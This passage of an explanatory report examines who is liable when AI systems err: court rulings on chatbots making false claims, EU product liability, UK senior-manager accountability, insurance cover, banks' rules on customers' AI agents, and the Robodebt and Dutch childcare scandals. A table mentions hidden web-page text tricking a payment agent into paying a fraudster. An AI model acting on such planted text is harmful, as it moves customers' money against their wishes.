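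The Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany reached a similar result in May 2026. A chatbot run by the cosmetic treatment company Aesthetify had told users that its two celebrity doctors were specialists in plastic surgery, which they were not. The company argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, that an outside firm had built it, and that its training material contained no such error. The court treated the chatbot's answers as the company's own conduct, according to the judgment published by Verbraucherzentrale NRW, the consumer association that sued. Aesthetify had easily reprogrammed the chatbot after the complaint, so the company evidently had enough control over it. The court added that the company should have anticipated such an obvious question before launch.

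The insurer could not change a rented model's inner workings either, but it could change the model's instructions and limits, so the same reasoning would probably apply. The court allowed an appeal, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) lists the ruling as not final in June.

Another German court held Google responsible for false statements about two publishers in its AI-generated search summaries. TechHelp's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims* (2026) notes that this was only a preliminary injunction. Google argued that users could check the linked sources, but the court rejected that defence, according to Android Authority's *Court actually holds Google responsible for everything AI Overviews get wrong* (2026).

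In January 2026, China's Hangzhou Internet Court ruled in favour of the developer of a chatbot that had given a user the wrong address for a university campus and "promised" him ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. As Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case* explains, the court held that the promise did not bind the developer, which would be liable only if it was at fault. But that developer offered a general-purpose chatbot, whereas Air Canada and Aesthetify used theirs to describe their own services. An insurer deciding claims under its own policies is much closer to their position.

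All these rulings concern what a system said, and no published ruling appears to deal with a language-model agent that wrongly refused a claim or moved money. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, much as it treats an employee who signs contracts in a company's name. California has partly moved in this direction. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), a 2025 state law bars defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, although they can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

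Suppliers may also have to answer to the people their systems affect. In July 2024 a federal court in California let a job applicant proceed with a discrimination suit against Workday, whose software screens applicants, on the theory that the company had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday had discriminated.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help injured patients more than travellers with unpaid claims. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026 to products placed on the market after that date, while the 1985 rules continue to cover older products. Governments sometimes miss such deadlines, so counsel should confirm that the national law is in force.

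The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person can therefore seek compensation from the manufacturer without proving carelessness. But it covers only death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data that the person did not use professionally. It does not cover a wrongly refused €900 claim, because that loss is purely financial.

Suppose eye-screening software wrongly clears a patient, who later loses her sight. To hold the manufacturer liable, she must show that the software was defective and that the defect caused her injury. One missed case would not prove a defect if the manufacturer had disclosed that the software misses about one case in eight. She would have a stronger case if an update had caused it to miss three in ten. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal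 link excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume it once she shows that it is likely. The manufacturer can't exclude this liability by contract, and a hospital that substantially modifies the software may itself become liable as a manufacturer.

The European Commission proposed a directive to make it easier to prove fault in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. People with purely financial losses therefore have to rely on contract law, data protection law and national negligence rules.

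### What a senior manager has to show

Regulators can act against the insurer even after it has paid every claimant. EU law makes insurers fully responsible for work they outsource, so the company can't refer the regulator to the model's supplier instead.

Britain can also hold individuals to account through its Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016 and to insurers since 2018. Ireland introduced a similar system in 2024. British firms must tell regulators what each senior manager is responsible for. If a firm breaks a rule, regulators can act against the manager responsible for that area if she didn't take the steps reasonably expected of someone in her position. The regulator has to prove this, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) says it will not judge managers with hindsight.

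One of the regime's conduct rules requires senior managers to delegate only to "an appropriate person" and to oversee that person effectively. A manager who lets a model refuse claims has arguably not delegated her responsibility to anyone, because a model is not a person. She is still running the process and has to show that she controlled it properly.

No published enforcement case appears to concern a language model's decision. The closest guide is the bank TSB's move to a new computer system in 2018, which locked many customers out of their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620 for failing to make sure the bank obtained enough assurance that its main supplier was ready. Regulators had already fined TSB itself £48.65 million.

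Suppose the travel insurer were British, and a supplier's update caused its model to misread a clause. Even if 50 travellers were wrongly refused before anyone noticed, the head of claims would have a good defence if she had required notice of updates, run the same test claims every week and followed up complaints. Her defence would be weak if she had accepted, without checking, the supplier's assurance that nothing important had changed, or had ignored three weeks of rising complaints. Logs and minutes from the time would show what she had done.

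In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee asked the FCA to explain, by the end of the year, how much assurance it expects from senior managers whose firms use AI. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, said in July that the regulator would need greater authority to keep up with AI, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). The Treasury and the regulators have been simplifying the senior managers regime since 2025, so firms should check the current rules.

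### Suppliers, insurers and the final bill

If the 800 refused claims averaged €400, the insurer has to pay out €320,000, but it owed that money anyway. Its loss is the cost of correcting the refusals. The approval sum included €1,000 of harm for each wrongful refusal, €600 of it for borrowing, lost time and distress. If the insurer pays each claimant that €600 and spends €10 reopening each file, it loses €488,000.

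The model's supplier will probably pay little of this. Suppliers' standard terms commonly cap liability at the fees paid over the previous 12 months. At €0.50 a claim, the insurer pays €20,000 a year, so the supplier would cover at most 4% of the loss. It may owe nothing, because suppliers rarely promise in their standard terms that a model's answers will be correct.

The supplier has a reason for the cap. If the chance of such a failure were 5% a year, full liability would cost it an average of €24,400 a year, more than the contract brings in. The insurer may have more success asking for a higher cap only on failures the supplier controls, such as leaking customer data or changing the model without the agreed notice.

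The insurer's own liability insurance may not pay either. Many older policies don't mention AI, so the two sides may dispute what the policy covers after a loss. Some American insurers have started to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wordings for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. W. R. Berkley drew up a broader "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' liability and professional errors. Insurers can choose whether to add these exclusions, so an organisation has to check its own policy at each renewal.

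Other insurers have begun to sell AI cover. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes policies launched at Lloyd's of London in May 2025 through the start-up Armilla. They cover legal claims by customers or others harmed by an AI product that underperforms. A buyer should check how the policy defines underperformance. It may pay if a model's accuracy falls from 97% to 90%, but it may not cover the 1,200 errors the model makes on 40,000 claims if accuracy stays at the expected 97%.

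Firms and managers must bear some costs themselves. The FCA bars British firms from insuring themselves against its fines and from paying fines it imposes on their managers.

### When the customer has an agent too

American banks face the reverse problem, because customers want to let their own AI agents manage their accounts. Meta launched a personal assistant called Muse in September 2026, and within a few days of each other in October, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and the brokerage Charles Schwab said they would not let outside agents act in customers' accounts (National Law Review, 2026). Schwab was blocking 10 to 20 attempts a week to move clients' money. Bank of America is also restricting agents while it works out who is liable for the payments they authorise (The Paypers, 2026).

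Other changes put the risk on customers. Since 24 November, Wells Fargo has been able to treat a request from an outside AI tool as if it came from the customer, according to the bank's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026). Realtid's *Bankerna* reports that customers must also keep proof that they have withdrawn an agent's access. In November, Citi made customers responsible for what their agents do, even if someone hacks the agent, according to TechRadar's *Major US banks crack down on AI agent use by customers*. The new terms don't apply to Citi's own AI tools. PNC and Citizens made similar changes, and JPMorgan's terms, which take effect on 1 January 2027, also make customers responsible for any agent they give access to.

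The banks have a genuine security concern, because their systems can't distinguish a customer from an agent using her password. They also have a financial interest in keeping agents out, because an agent could move idle savings to an account that pays more interest. The Paypers cites an estimate that paying 3% on deposits that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year.

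A bank's terms don't automatically override federal consumer law, as Black Enterprise's *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (2026) points out. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits a customer's loss from unauthorised transfers, usually to $50 if she reports a lost or stolen card or password within two business days. A contract can't waive that protection, but the protection may not cover an agent's mistakes. If a customer gives an agent her credentials, the law presumes she authorised its transfers, even those that go beyond her instructions, according to Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). The Consumer Bankers Association, a lobby group, is slightly less certain. Its *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) concludes that consumers "may be liable" for such mistakes.

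| What happens | Likely position under federal rules |
|---|---|
| The agent misunderstands an instruction and pays the wrong person | Authorised, so the customer bears the loss |
| The agent keeps paying after the customer has told the bank to stop accepting its instructions | Unauthorised |
| A thief steals the password from the agent's provider and uses it | Probably unauthorised |
| Text hidden on a web page tricks the agent into paying a fraudster | Unsettled |

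The third row conflicts with Citi's new terms. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* tre
 transfers made with credentials stolen in a data breach as unauthorised. A customer whose agent is hacked may therefore have a good claim against the bank, whatever the terms of her agreement.

The banks, much like the tribunal in the Air Canada case, are holding whoever deploys an agent responsible for what it does. But the case for making a customer bear every loss is weaker, because she can do little to test or change Meta's assistant, whereas Air Canada chose its chatbot and could correct it.

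### How responsibility dispersed in Australia and the Netherlands

Two public scandals, neither involving a reasoning model, show that many people can share responsibility for an automated system without any of them stopping it.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared people's welfare payments with their tax records. Software estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing her annual income by 26. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including when she was properly claiming benefits. The government then demanded that she repay benefits unless she could prove the estimate wrong.

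The government unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. In 2023 a royal commission called the scheme "crude and cruel" and found it neither fair nor legal. Government lawyers had warned in 2014 that this use of averaging did not comply with the law, but the warning never reached the Cabinet. One department ran the scheme and another was responsible for the underlying law, so each could assume that the other had settled the legal question.

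Few individuals suffered serious consequences over Robodebt. In 2024 the Australian Public Service Commission found that 12 current and former officials, including two former department heads, had breached the code of conduct 97 times. It could not penalise those who had left. The royal commission found that Scott Morrison, a minister when the scheme began and later prime minister, had allowed the Cabinet to be misled, which he denies. The National Anti-Corruption Commission first declined to investigate six people the royal commission had referred to it, then reversed that decision in February 2025. Taxpayers funded the compensation, with A$112 million paid under the first settlement and a further A$475 million agreed to by the government in September 2025.

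In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly treated many parents as childcare-benefit fraudsters between about 2005 and 2019. It often demanded that they repay everything they had received, which could be tens of thousands of euros. As part of the process, a statistical model chose applications for checking and counted lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that staff who checked these applications were not told why the model had flagged them. The authorities have since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims.

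A parliamentary inquiry called this an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020. It blamed ministers, tax officials, the parliament that had passed a harsh law, and the courts that had upheld its strict application. The government resigned in January 2021, though Mark Rutte won the election two months later and remained prime minister. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million and later another €3.7 million, both paid with public money.

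In both countries, ministers and senior officials were already formally accountable. A more useful safeguard would have been one person who received the legal warnings and complaints and had the power to stop the system.

### Would one accountable executive solve it?

Blame can also fall too heavily on one person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone" in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person working with an automated system can absorb the blame for a failure she had little control over, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is the crash of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Much of the blame fell on the pilots, who had to take over suddenly in confusing conditions after ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors and the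 autopilot disconnected.

In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Federal investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone and that Uber had supervised its drivers inadequately. Prosecutors did not charge the company. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. She was partly at fault, but she was not responsible for how Uber had designed and supervised the tests.

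A handler who has three minutes to sign off on each of the travel insurer's 160 daily claims could be in a similar position. If a newspaper reports that the insurer wrongly refused a family's claim, the company can point to her name on the file.

Making one executive accountable puts the blame on someone with more power. It also helps before anything goes wrong, because an executive who knows she will have to answer for the model has a reason to ask about complaints and insist on tests.

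The executive can also become a crumple zone, taking the blame for failures she had little power to prevent. Suppose the insurer names its head of claims as the system's owner after the board has cut her staff and the technology department has signed a contract that lets the supplier change the model without notice. Dismissing her after a failure would mainly protect the people who made those choices. The board can check for this in advance by listing the most likely failures and asking what she would need to prevent or limit each one.

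| Possible failure | What the executive needs |
|---|---|
| An update changes how the model reads a clause | Notice of updates, and the authority to suspend the model |
| The model wrongly refuses a whole class of claims | Direct access to complaints and audit results |
| Managers loosen the limits to clear a backlog | A veto over changes to the limits |
| Handlers approve proposals without reading them | A budget for more staff, or the right to reduce the number of reviews |

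If she lacks any of these, the board should either provide them or accept responsibility for that failure itself.

Personal accountability gives her another reason to refuse a good system. A "reasonable steps" test reduces this problem because she is judged on what she did, not only on how things turned out. The insurer could adopt the same test in its internal rules, even where no regulator requires it.

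Even if an executive is held accountable, the insurer still has to find and compensate all 800 claimants, including those who never complained.
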